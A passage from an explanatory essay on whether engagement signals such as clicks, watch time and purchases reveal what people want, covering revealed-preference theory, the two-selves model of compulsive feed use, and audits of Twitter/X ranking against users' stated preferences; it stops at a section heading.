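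The extra use had no significant effect on wellbeing, and neither did switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it. These results are weak evidence against a benefit, because the survey asked about life satisfaction, which a change to one feed is unlikely to affect much. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect satisfaction or wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect.

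A smaller study, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), asked people about the platform itself. It used a browser extension to give 243 X users a week of each feed in random order. Switching feeds significantly changed what people did on the site but barely changed what they thought of it. A week may be too short for opinions to form, so the result mainly shows how much behaviour can change while opinions stay nearly the same during a product test of normal length.

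The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues also suggests that a feed can create some of the preferences it later detects. People who moved to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events, and more likely to follow conservative activists. They kept following those accounts, so if they had switched back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Moving people off the algorithm had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain the Meta result, since the people in that study had already been using the algorithm and kept the accounts it had led them to follow, but they can't rule out that users who choose a chronological feed react differently.

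Recommender systems treat following an account as strong evidence of interest. Here the random assignment caused some of the follows, so they partly reflect what the algorithm had shown people. The new interest may still be real, since recommender systems are meant to introduce people to things they turn out to like. But a platform can't cite the resulting behaviour as independent proof that it had been giving people what they wanted all along. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that the Meta study could not capture wider effects of this kind either, such as changes in what people choose to post.

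### Choosing without preferring

Philosophers and economists have raised more general doubts about inferring wants from choices. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist Amartya Sen discussed Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. If it had given up deliberating and eaten one, an observer would have inferred that it thought that haystack at least as good as the other, even though it had reached no view.

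People using feeds often have no clear preference among the options, so they take whatever comes next because comparing it with everything else would be tiresome. The usual argument that such noise averages out holds only when chance decides which option comes first. In that case, a person with no preference between cookery and gardening videos should choose each about equally often over a year. On a feed, the ranking decides the order, so people who are indifferent tend to choose whatever it puts at the top.

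Sen also argued that sensible people can fail Samuelson's consistency test. In one of his later examples, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. She fails the test because she chose nothing over an apple in the first case and did the opposite in the second. A theorist can remove the inconsistency by describing the options more fully, so that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" count as different acts. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing about manners, which a record of apples taken does not include.

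Sen's 1977 essay *Rational Fools* distinguishes sympathy, where other people's suffering upsets us and we act partly to feel better, from commitment, where we act because we think something is wrong, even if doing so brings us no benefit. Someone may watch a long report on a famine out of commitment, because they believe they ought to know about it. A system that treats watch time as a measure of enjoyment would wrongly count this as enjoyment and may recommend more famine footage.

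The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024) that preferences rank alternatives in light of everything that matters to the person, including duty. On this account, a viewer who watches a report out of duty does prefer to watch it, all things considered. Choices can therefore still show what people prefer, but people may prefer things that don't benefit them. Platforms that treat watch time as a sign of both preference and personal benefit need to distinguish the two.

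Hausman is himself a critic of revealed preference, for a different reason. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he argued that the notion is unclear and that economists should abandon it. A choice depends on what a person believes as well as on what they want. Suppose Nora taps a video when its value to her, multiplied by the chance that it delivers what its title promises, exceeds the value of her time:

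she taps if (chance it delivers) × (value if it does) > value of her time

Suppose a viewer's time is worth 1 to her. She will tap a video that would be worth 10 if it turned out as promised, even if she thinks the chance of that is only 20 per cent. The expected value is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than her time is worth. She will also tap a video that would be worth only 2.5 if she is 80 per cent sure of it, because 0.8 × 2.5 is also 2. The tap looks the same in both cases, although she values the first video four times as much as the second. A misleading thumbnail attracts taps by raising her estimate of the chance without making the video any better.

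The philosopher Johanna Thoma replied to this kind of argument in 2021. She accepted that beliefs matter, but only for describing the options. On this view, Nora chose a video that would probably show a storm near her town, not a worthless video, and her tap does reveal that she preferred that option to doing something else. This is a good defence of the theory, but it helps a platform less, because the platform's log records which video she tapped and not what she expected to see.

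Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, reviews the further argument that if preferences are only patterns in what people choose, they can't also cause those choices. This mostly doesn't matter for prediction, since a model can predict that Nora will watch another video of people arguing without identifying the reason. But a platform also uses its predictions to change what people see, and then the cause matters. Showing Nora more of these videos will please her if she watches because she enjoys them, but not if she watches because she is tired and the next video starts by itself.

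People have preferences that they never get the chance to act on. In their chapter on the *principle of revealed preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) give the example of preferring one season to another. Likewise, a user who would love a feed that is empty after ten in the evening can't reveal that preference on a platform that doesn't offer one.

### Clicks, watch time and purchases compared

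These objections apply unevenly to the three signals, because people know more and give up more in some cases than in others.

| Signal | What the person has to go on | What it costs them | What may correct the record later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | A title and a picture | A moment | They leave almost at once |
| Watch time | The part they have already seen | The time itself | They skip similar items or ask for fewer |
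| Purchase | A description, reviews and a price | Money | They return it |

Clicks are the weakest evidence of the three. A person clicks before seeing the item, and whether they click depends heavily on the layout of the page. Jannach and Jugovac describe a news site where a more sophisticated algorithm raised the click-through rate by 35 per cent. When the researchers later changed the position and size of the recommendation box, the rate rose by 100 per cent, even though readers' interest in the news had not doubled.

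More clicks on recommendations don't necessarily mean more use of a site. At Google News, an algorithm that took account of local trends raised clicks on recommended stories by around 30 per cent among relatively active users, but those clicks came from other parts of the page, and total clicks on the site did not rise. In a test in a shop for mobile phone games, neither views nor downloads reliably predicted sales. Some algorithms got people to look at more games without downloading them, while others favoured games with free trials, which people downloaded often.

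Clicks can still carry useful information. In a test at eBay, a new ranking method raised clicks by about 3 per cent but revenue by 6 per cent, so the two at least moved in the same direction. However, a company can't tell from clicks alone whether its situation is like eBay's or the games shop's.

Watch time is better evidence than clicks because viewers can stop a video once they see what it is. But it is still as ambiguous as the twelve-second pause in Brown's example, and Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, adds that people may finish a video because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. People may also keep watching out of inertia, especially when the next video plays automatically. Trattner also describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring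 and the reader loses interest in the subject, but the feed may keep recommending articles about it. The reading was excellent evidence of what the person wanted during those two weeks, and it becomes misleading only if the system treats a temporary need as a lasting taste.

Purchases meet more of the conditions in Samuelson's theory than clicks or watch time do. The buyer usually knows the price, could have kept the money, and has some idea of the alternatives. But a purchase doesn't show whose wants it serves. If Nora buys a fishing rod for her father, the shop may recommend bait to her for months. She may also buy on impulse, which the next section covers using a formal model of conflicting selves.

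Product returns correct some of the errors in purchase data. If a shopper sends back a coat, the shop can learn from two choices, and she made the second after trying the coat on. But returning things takes effort, so people keep many coats they regret buying, and these count as successes. A sale is also poor evidence that the recommendation helped, because people would have bought many of the recommended items anyway, as Jannach and Jugovac note.

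Paying for the full version of a mobile game after a free trial is better evidence of what a person wants than most behaviour is. The buyer has tried the game, knows the price and could have stopped after the trial without paying. The experiment in the games shop did not establish how often people bought a game after trying it.

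## How can maximising engagement leave people worse off, even on a well-meaning platform?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform that wants only to make its users happy can still leave them worse off if it can see only what they do. Many critics blame bad feeds on advertising, because a platform that sells attention gains from every extra minute its users stay, but this problem can arise without that incentive. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but the host may kindly refill the crisps while the guest is hoping that someone will take them away.

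### Two selves in one session

The model splits a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead about whether the session is worth the time. The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and four quantities determine what happens.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The probability that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one |
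| q | The probability that the reflective self still wants more after an item |
| v | The average value of an item to the reflective self while it is interested |
| W | What the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere |

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. They count only the reflective self's benefit as the user's real benefit, and that choice needs a separate justification.

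A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough. It always contains one item, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so its expected length is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each of these items adds v and subtracts W.

In the second phase the user would like to leave, but can only do so after an item that fails to grab the impulsive self. This phase contains at least one item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). The reflective self gains nothing from these items and loses W on each. Adding the two phases gives

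expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, and that the platform changes only p.

| p | Expected length (items) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
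| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.625 | 6.67 | 0.83 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 7.5 | 0 |
| Above 5/7 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

As p rises to 5/7, sessions get 50 per cent longer and the benefit disappears. Any further increase makes the user quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that whenever only p changes, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit. They also remark that people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

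Tracking retention, which Netflix's engineers preferred to viewing hours, would give this platform little warning, because the user keeps coming back as the benefit falls from 2.5 to zero.

### One number, two explanations

Suppose the platform tests a change and the average session grows from 5 items to 6.67. Better content could be the cause. If q rises to 0.85 and v to 1.55 while p stays at 0, the expected length is 1/0.15, or 6.67, and the benefit rises from 2.5 to 3.67. More compulsive content could also be the cause, since raising p to 0.625 gives the same length but cuts the benefit to 0.83. The platform would see the same session length in both cases, and so would a charity that offered a browser plug-in to re-rank people's feeds for their own good, if it had only their activity to go on.

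Maximising engagement can also leave people worse off without any compulsion. A platform could replace a short, useful tutorial with a long series that is slow to reach the point. With p at 0, q at 0.9 and v at 1.2, the session doubles to 10 items but the benefit falls to 2. The user stays because they need longer to get what they came for, not because of impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the content that maximises session length is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving less value per item.

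They also show that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds 0.1 and every item is worth about 1.5 on average, maximising session length reduces the user's benefit by at most about 0.17. Defenders of engagement can reasonably say that some services meet these conditions, but session lengths alone aren't enough to tell whether a particular service does, because that depends on its content.

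### When better content is also more compulsive

A thriller that makes people start the next episode may also be better television. The earlier cases in the model leave this out, because they treat moreishness, p, as either harmless or purely bad. The third case lets value rise with moreishness, so that v = v₀ + αp, where v₀ is the starting value and α is how much value rises with each unit of p. The results below use the same W and q as before, with v₀ = 1.5 and α = 0.8.

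| p | v | Expected length | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.14 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 0.856 | 2.18 | 10.9 | 0 |

Pursuing longer sessions helps the user until p reaches 0.5. Beyond that it hurts them, and the longest sessions again bring no benefit. A company that checked early on and found engagement and satisfaction rising together would have been right at the time, but could then keep pursuing engagement for years after that stopped being true. Some compulsion benefits the user in this example, so driving p down to zero would also be a mistake. But if α were 0.2 or less, the extra quality would never make up for the lost time.

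Other user behaviour can help a platform work out which case it is in. Suppose two users both have v at 1.5 and q at 0.8, but their time elsewhere is worth 1 and 0.5 respectively. When p is 0.5, both use the app and view 6 items per session. When p rises to 0.8, the first user quits and the second views 9 items per session. Average session length among active users rises from 6 to 9, but total viewing falls from 12 to 9 and half the users are gone. Retention is more useful here than it was for a single user, because the people with the best alternatives leave first.

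A platform can also learn from how people respond to design changes. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with low moreishness and low value. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, they had probably stopped enjoying the session. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

Giving people more to choose from can also leave them worse off. If each thumbnail on a page has a 20 per cent chance of tempting the user's impulsive self, the chance that at least one of five will do so is 67 per cent. Maximising engagement therefore tends to produce longer menus than are good for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case where the longer menu is better for the user and leads to less viewing.

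### What the model leaves out

The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues did not estimate p, q or v for any real platform. It shows that a well-meaning platform could harm its users in this way, but not how often platforms do.

The model makes several strong assumptions. Every item comes from the same distribution, so the feed doesn't adapt during a session as TikTok's does. Past use doesn't change what the user wants, so the model leaves out habit formation, and moreishness is not the same as addiction. The reflective self gets nothing from items after it loses interest. In a variant where each item is worth a constant fraction of the one before, users behave similarly, but as the feed becomes more moreish, session length rises in stretches broken by sudden drops, because the reflective self wants to leave earlier.

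For quitting to serve as a warning, users must also be able to judge accurately what a visit will be worth. Someone who kept underestimating how long they would stay would go on opening the app after visits had begun to leave them worse off, and the warning would come late or never.

The platform might get no warning even if users judged correctly, because W can depend on what other people do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which college students' answers about TikTok and Instagram affected real payments. The students benefited from the platforms by the standard measure, but the benefit became negative once the researchers counted the harm that a platform's existence does to people who don't use it. A student may rationally stay on Instagram because everyone else is there, while preferring that it did not exist.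 In the two-selves model, this student has a low W but keeps using the app, so the platform has no sign that anything is wrong.

Users might also resist by training the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) adapts the model so that the reflective self decides whether to start on an item and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose they listen for 30 minutes once they start on the singer, but only 10 minutes for calm music. An algorithm that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless they accept fewer than one in three of those offers, because accepting a third would average 10 minutes per offer, the same as calm music.

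Each time users refuse a recommendation, they give up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and that the rest end up adapting to the algorithm. Users wouldn't need to look nearly as far ahead if they had a button that took a little effort to use and only signalled disinterest. This too is a theoretical result, but it counts against the reply that users who dislike their feeds could easily fix them.

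### Enrichment, temptation and the alternatives

The two-selves model concerns how long people stay, but on a service such as Netflix it also matters what they pick. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two scores for each user. Enrichment is the value the user gets from it, and temptation is its immediate pull. When choosing, the user picks the option with the highest

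choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment at that moment. The options always include something outside the platform, such as sleeping or using another app. The same formula fits an impulse purchase, where the outside option is keeping the money.

A recommender that suggested only the most enriching items would often fail. One of the three researchers chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts almost four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

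The best recommender in this model suggests the item with the highest value of

(chance the user picks it) × (its enrichment) + (chance they don't) × (average enrichment of what they do instead)

The following invented numbers use examples that Anwar and colleagues discuss. The user's λ is 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lecture | 9 | 1 | 3 |
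| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Outside: online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Outside: exam revision | 10 | 2 | 4 |

If the user's alternative is gambling, recommending the lecture is useless, because they ignore it and gamble. They would choose the science show over gambling, and it gives them an enrichment of 6. If the alternative is revision, the science show does harm, because it replaces revision worth 10. The lecture is then the best recommendation, because it is too dull to draw them away from revising. When the platform doesn't know which alternative the user faces, it should recommend the show if the chance of gambling is above 40 per cent and the lecture otherwise.

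A recommender that maximised clicks would offer the cat video every time and leave the user with an enrichment of 1. It would never suggest something for the user to turn down, though that is sometimes the best choice in this model. An extra suggestion can also do harm, because one very tempting but worthless item can draw the user away from everything else on the list.

Anwar and colleagues prove that their strategy is optimal if the platform knows everything except which outside option is available at the time. A real platform would have to estimate enrichment and temptation from ratings and choices, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. It would also have to ask users how worthwhile their time elsewhere is.

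In simulations with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items, the strategy beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone and temptation alone, even when it had to estimate these quantities. But recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings when the outside options were less enriching and more tempting than the platform's items, because it kept users away from those worse options.

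The researchers then used the MovieLens collection of 32 million film ratings. Because it doesn't record which films people passed over, they simulated the choices. They also assumed that ratings measured enrichment, fitted their model to the resulting data and treated the fitted model as the truth. Their recommender again performed best, but this test relied on the model's own assumptions. The recommender has not yet been tested on people making real choices, and such a test would have to show that the two scores can be told apart outside a simulation. The model also suits YouTube and Netflix better than a feed such as Instagram's, where being shown a post is almost the same as consuming it.

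### Are impulsive reactions easier to predict?

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that real platforms tend to favour tempting content over content that people value on reflection. Lerman attributes this to functional misalignment, a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour that an algorithm optimises and the human goals that its predictions should serve. The argument builds on *The Inversion Problem*, in which Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) observe that recommenders predict clicks while their designers hope to identify preferences. Lerman adds that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and more alike from person to person, so an algorithm that learns from behaviour mostly learns to trigger them. On this view, more data and more accurate models would not help, and might make things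 worse.

The evidence Lerman cites for predictability is indirect. In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2017) analysed votes in 250 question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange. As the number of answers to a question grew, votes became easier to predict and depended more on shortcuts, such as an answer's place in the list and how much of the screen it filled. This may well be because people take shortcuts when they have too much to read, but Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that those who vote later, when there are more answers, may be a different sort of voter. They didn't measure how quickly anyone decided, so the study doesn't directly compare fast reactions with slow ones.

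*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested a related claim, that algorithms trained on hasty choices pick up tendencies people show less when they have time. In the experiment, 981 people chose films from recommendations labelled with randomly assigned recommender names. Some had five minutes and a fast clock showing milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slow clock. Participants were more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested their own race or gender group, by 1.4 percentage points when unhurried and 3.1 points when rushed. An algorithm trained on the unhurried choices ranked own-group recommendations about 1 place higher than others, and one trained on the rushed choices ranked them 2.7 places higher.

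A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. Neither the rushed nor the unhurried participants significantly favoured their own group, yet the algorithms ranked own-group recommendations higher, by 3.3 places after rushed choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. An algorithm averages over many choices and then sorts, so a small, uncertain difference in clicks can become a visible difference in rank. A trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025) describes a larger test with 3,200 white men and a one-minute version of the rushed condition, but gives no results.

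Agan and colleagues also found that Facebook's News Feed ranked posts by American users' friends of other races lower than posts by friends of their own race, even after accounting for how much each user wanted to see each post. They found no such gap in People You May Know, where Facebook suggests new friends and users report choosing more carefully. The pattern was the same for Hindus and Muslims in India. This fits the theory, but the two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them.

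These experiments concern bias, and they don't show that fast reactions are easier to predict. Predictability alone wouldn't push a post up a feed, because a system may be very good at predicting that someone will ignore it. But predictability could affect ranking through the scoring formula. Suppose a platform can predict clicks well, and its estimates range from 2 to 30 per cent across posts. It can barely predict whether people will be glad a week later that they saw a post, and those estimates all lie between 19 and 21 per cent. The range of the click estimates is then 14 times as wide. Unless the platform gives the estimates of later satisfaction a far larger weight, clicks will largely decide the order of posts, even if its managers care more about satisfaction. This is a plausible way for Lerman's first mechanism to work, but it still needs testing on a real ranking system.

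### Feedback loops

The second mechanism is a feedback loop in which the algorithm learns from people's behaviour and decides what they see, which affects what they do next. In an invented example, a feed starts with equal numbers of quiet and angry posts, and a user clicks on 10 per cent of the quiet ones and 12 per cent of the angry ones. If the feed divides its space each day in proportion to the previous day's clicks, angry posts fill 71 per cent of it after five days and 86 per cent after ten, even though the user's tastes haven't changed. A better-designed system would correct for how often it had shown each kind, but if it ranked only by the chance of a click, it would still put the angry posts first.

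Experiments provide good evidence that such loops exist. In the MusicLab experiment of 2006, which Lerman describes, people listened to songs by unknown artists in a list ordered by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but the hits varied widely between groups that had started out identical. The researchers also measured each song's quality separately and found that it predicted success poorly. The X experiment described in the previous section found part of a loop on a real platform, since people kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to. Agan and colleagues report suggestive evidence of another loop, in which ranking own-group items higher led people to choose still more of them.

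A feedback loop can amplify whatever goes into it, not only fast reactions. MusicLab ranked songs by downloads, which may have been careful choices, and popularity still drifted away from quality. This evidence therefore doesn't show that platforms amplify impulse in particular. That claim depends on the first mechanism, which is less well tested.

Lerman's third mechanism is the most speculative. Lerman argues that when millions of people use such systems, the loops produce political hostility and contribute to mental illness among teenagers, but accepts that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the mental illness. Meta's 2020 experiment detected no effect on polarization. A three-month experiment could miss a loop that works over years, but this also makes the claim harder to test. Lerman cites field experiments in which alternative rankings modestly reduced polarization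 without losing much engagement. These results suggest that ranking has some effect on hostility, but not that it works by exploiting people's fastest reactions.

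## How far apart are what people engage with and what they say they want?

The two-selves model explains how engagement could differ from what people value, but only evidence from real users can show how large the difference is. The most direct way to measure it is to ask people about each post a platform has picked for them. Smitha Milli and five colleagues did this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023 and published the results in 2025 as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

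### Twitter's ranking in 2023

The researchers recruited 806 American users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranked feed would have shown each person, and hid the page so that participants didn't see the tweets before the survey. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all of the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author was expressing, how it made them feel and, if it was political, whether the author was hostile to political opponents. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, and could answer "indifferent".

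The chronological tweets controlled for whom participants chose to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking, so the researchers compared the two sets. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

The table gives the main differences in standard deviations. The last column converts each difference into a rough estimate of how often a random tweet from the ranked feed would score higher than one from the chronological feed, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

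| What participants judged | Ranked feed compared with chronological | Ranked tweet scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | 63% of the time |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 | 57% |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 | 52% |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 | 45% |

Twitter's algorithm picked much angrier tweets than a chronological feed did, yet people said they wanted to see its choices only slightly more. The difference in behaviour was far larger. In Twitter's own long-running experiment, people with the chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day.

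The overall figure is still positive, which counts in favor of engagement ranking. People objected to the political tweets, where the ranking raised expressed anger by 0.75 standard deviations, but they probably liked its other choices better. The ranked tweets made readers feel angrier (+0.27) but also slightly happier (+0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tests its algorithms for retention and that pleasant feelings should bring people back.

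After reading the ranked tweets, participants felt worse about the other political side (−0.17) and a little better about their own (+0.08). These were reactions to single tweets and may not last, since Meta's 2020 experiment detected no effect on polarization after three months.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and answering the same questions about twenty tweets is tiring. Twitter's algorithm had also already influenced whom people followed, so the chronological tweets reflected some of its effect too. The audit may therefore understate the ranking's effect over the years.

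### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by whether people said they wanted them. They gave each tweet 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Suppose a reader said yes to 7 of the 20 tweets, was indifferent to 8 and said no to 5. The new feed would contain the 7 they wanted and 3 drawn at random from the 8 they were indifferent to.

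These feeds expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile. This is only weak support for asking people what they want, because nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, including attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the simulated feed and Twitter's.

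People may prefer to hear from those who agree with them. They may also have had little to choose from, because there were only about twenty tweets and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. A reader who would welcome a civil post from an opponent can't say so if the twenty don't include one. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, so in the example above the last three places would go to the least hostile of the eight. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more posts from their own side, but it added a goal that the researchers chose and readers had not asked for.

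Agan and colleagues found that Facebook's News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower than users' stated interest would justify. Ranking by stated preferences would have shown those users more posts from the other group, whereas on Twitter it showed people fewer posts from the other party. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly deliberate, while racial favouritism is more of a reflex.

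That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The Facebook study was about friends, whom users had chosen, while political opponents on Twitter are often strangers. People may also be more willing to tell a researcher that they don't want to hear from Republicans than that they don't want to hear from friends of another race. Neither study shows whether asking people what they want would generally make feeds more open or more closed.

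### X in 2024

Twitter has since changed its name and replaced its ranking code, so the 2023 audit is now mainly a historical record. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report a later audit, based on 715 American users in September and October 2024, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Participants rated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature, rather than answering questions about individual posts. A language model trained on human judgments then identified the values expressed in the posts.

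The researchers then compared rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Participants' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that made X's algorithm more likely to promote a post. People had chosen accounts that suited their values fairly well, and the algorithm then tended to promote posts that suited them less.

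The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive, so their result is close to zero and its direction is uncertain.

Epstein and colleagues also recorded what participants did in the following 24 hours, and found that the answer depended on the action.

| Action | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
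|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Likes and reposts were reasonable evidence of what people cared about, but replies were close to useless, perhaps because people often reply to argue. The researchers propose that Democrats reply to posts they disagree with, and that X's algorithm treats those replies as interest and shows them more such posts. X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, and the August 2026 weights still gave it about ten times the weight.

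The explanation needs more testing, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. The table is based on 961 actions by 149 people, and about 65 of those actions (6.8 per cent) were replies. People may also care about something without wanting to read about it. A nurse who values caring for others most may use X only for football. The 2023 audit avoided this problem because participants answered questions about the tweets themselves. Still, both studies found the clearest mismatch around political conflict, despite using different methods.

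### Recommending what people would ideally read

Audits describe a platform's existing ranking. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommenders to test the effects of optimizing for something else, in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then used the answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

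For about half of these people, both models would have recommended the same article. The scores below are out of 100 and come from the other half.

| Article chosen by | How much they actually wanted to read it | How much they ideally wanted to read it |
|---|---|---|
| The model of actual preferences | 56.5 | 50.3 |
| The model of ideal preferences | 52.1 | 65.1 |

The second article scored about 4 points lower than the first on actual wanting and about 15 points higher on ideal wanting. On these figures, a recommender could serve people's ideals much better without giving them articles they don't want to read.

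In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 articles and then received a recommendation based on their actual preferences, their ideal preferences or neither. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. They could read the recommended article or take one at random from a set of ten. Of those offered the "actual" article, 52 per cent accepted, against 40 per cent of those offered the "ideal" one. Everybody then had to read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so that the later ratings didn't come only from people who had accepted it.

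Readers enjoyed the "actual" article more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale), but they felt better off after reading the "ideal" one (3.91 against 3.20) and more often felt that their time had been well spent. They would pay slightly more for the service that recommended the "ideal" article ($2.19 a month against $1.84) and were a little more inclined to use that service again (3.48 against 3.30).

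This is good evidence that enjoyment, clicks and a sense of benefit can favour different articles, but the experiment probably exaggerates the gap. Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles because they had produced large differences between actual and ideal preferences. In their main sample, the "ideal" model tended to favour personal finance tips and the "actual" model a paternity scandal. The difference is smaller for most of what people see in a feed.

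Both sets of preferences were also self-reported. People are likely to give a respectable answer when asked "How much would you ideally want to read this?", and someone who has just read about pensions may feel obliged to say they benefited. The only real choice in the study was whether to accept the article, and the "actual" model did better on that measure. Nobody paid for the service or came back to it the following week, so the apparent advantage for companies is still based on what people said they would do.

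### Gaps between one choice and another

Economists who distrust survey answers can use behaviour alone to look for a gap between what people do and what they want. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a randomised experiment that let some participants limit their own future screen time. These participants cut their use substantially, which suggests that they had been using their phones more than they wanted, since otherwise they would have gained nothing from a limit. The researchers also paid some participants to use social media less for a while. Those participants kept using it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their use had been partly habit.

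From these results and a model of habit and temptation, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. For someone who spends an hour a day on it, that would be about 19 minutes. The estimate depends on the model and assumes that what people planned in advance is what they really wanted. But it doesn't depend on anyone's wish to sound sensible in a survey, since the limits stopped people from using apps they would otherwise have used. It also implies that people would choose most of their social media use in advance.

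Film rentals show a similar conflict. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman studied customers of an online DVD rental service, who ordered films in advance. Customers took longer to return films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, than films they simply wanted to watch, such as action films. They were also more likely to return two films in the reverse of the order they rented them when they had rented the film they felt they should watch first. The difference in how long they kept the two kinds of film shrank as they gained experience with the service.

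A company that counted rentals would conclude that these customers liked documentaries more than their viewing suggested, while one that counted viewing might stop offering documentaries to people who meant to watch them. Renting and viewing are both behaviour, so a platform that trusts behaviour over words still has to decide which of the two is better evidence of what the customer values.

There is less evidence about regret over purchases. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated how much shoppers gained when a shop ranked products for each person instead of listing bestsellers first. The gains in consumer surplus, meaning what a product is worth to the buyer beyond its price, were substantial but uneven. This supports personalised ranking in shops, but economists usually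 estimate consumer surplus from what people choose to buy, so, like sales figures, it doesn't show which purchases people regret.

### Young adults and people with ADHD

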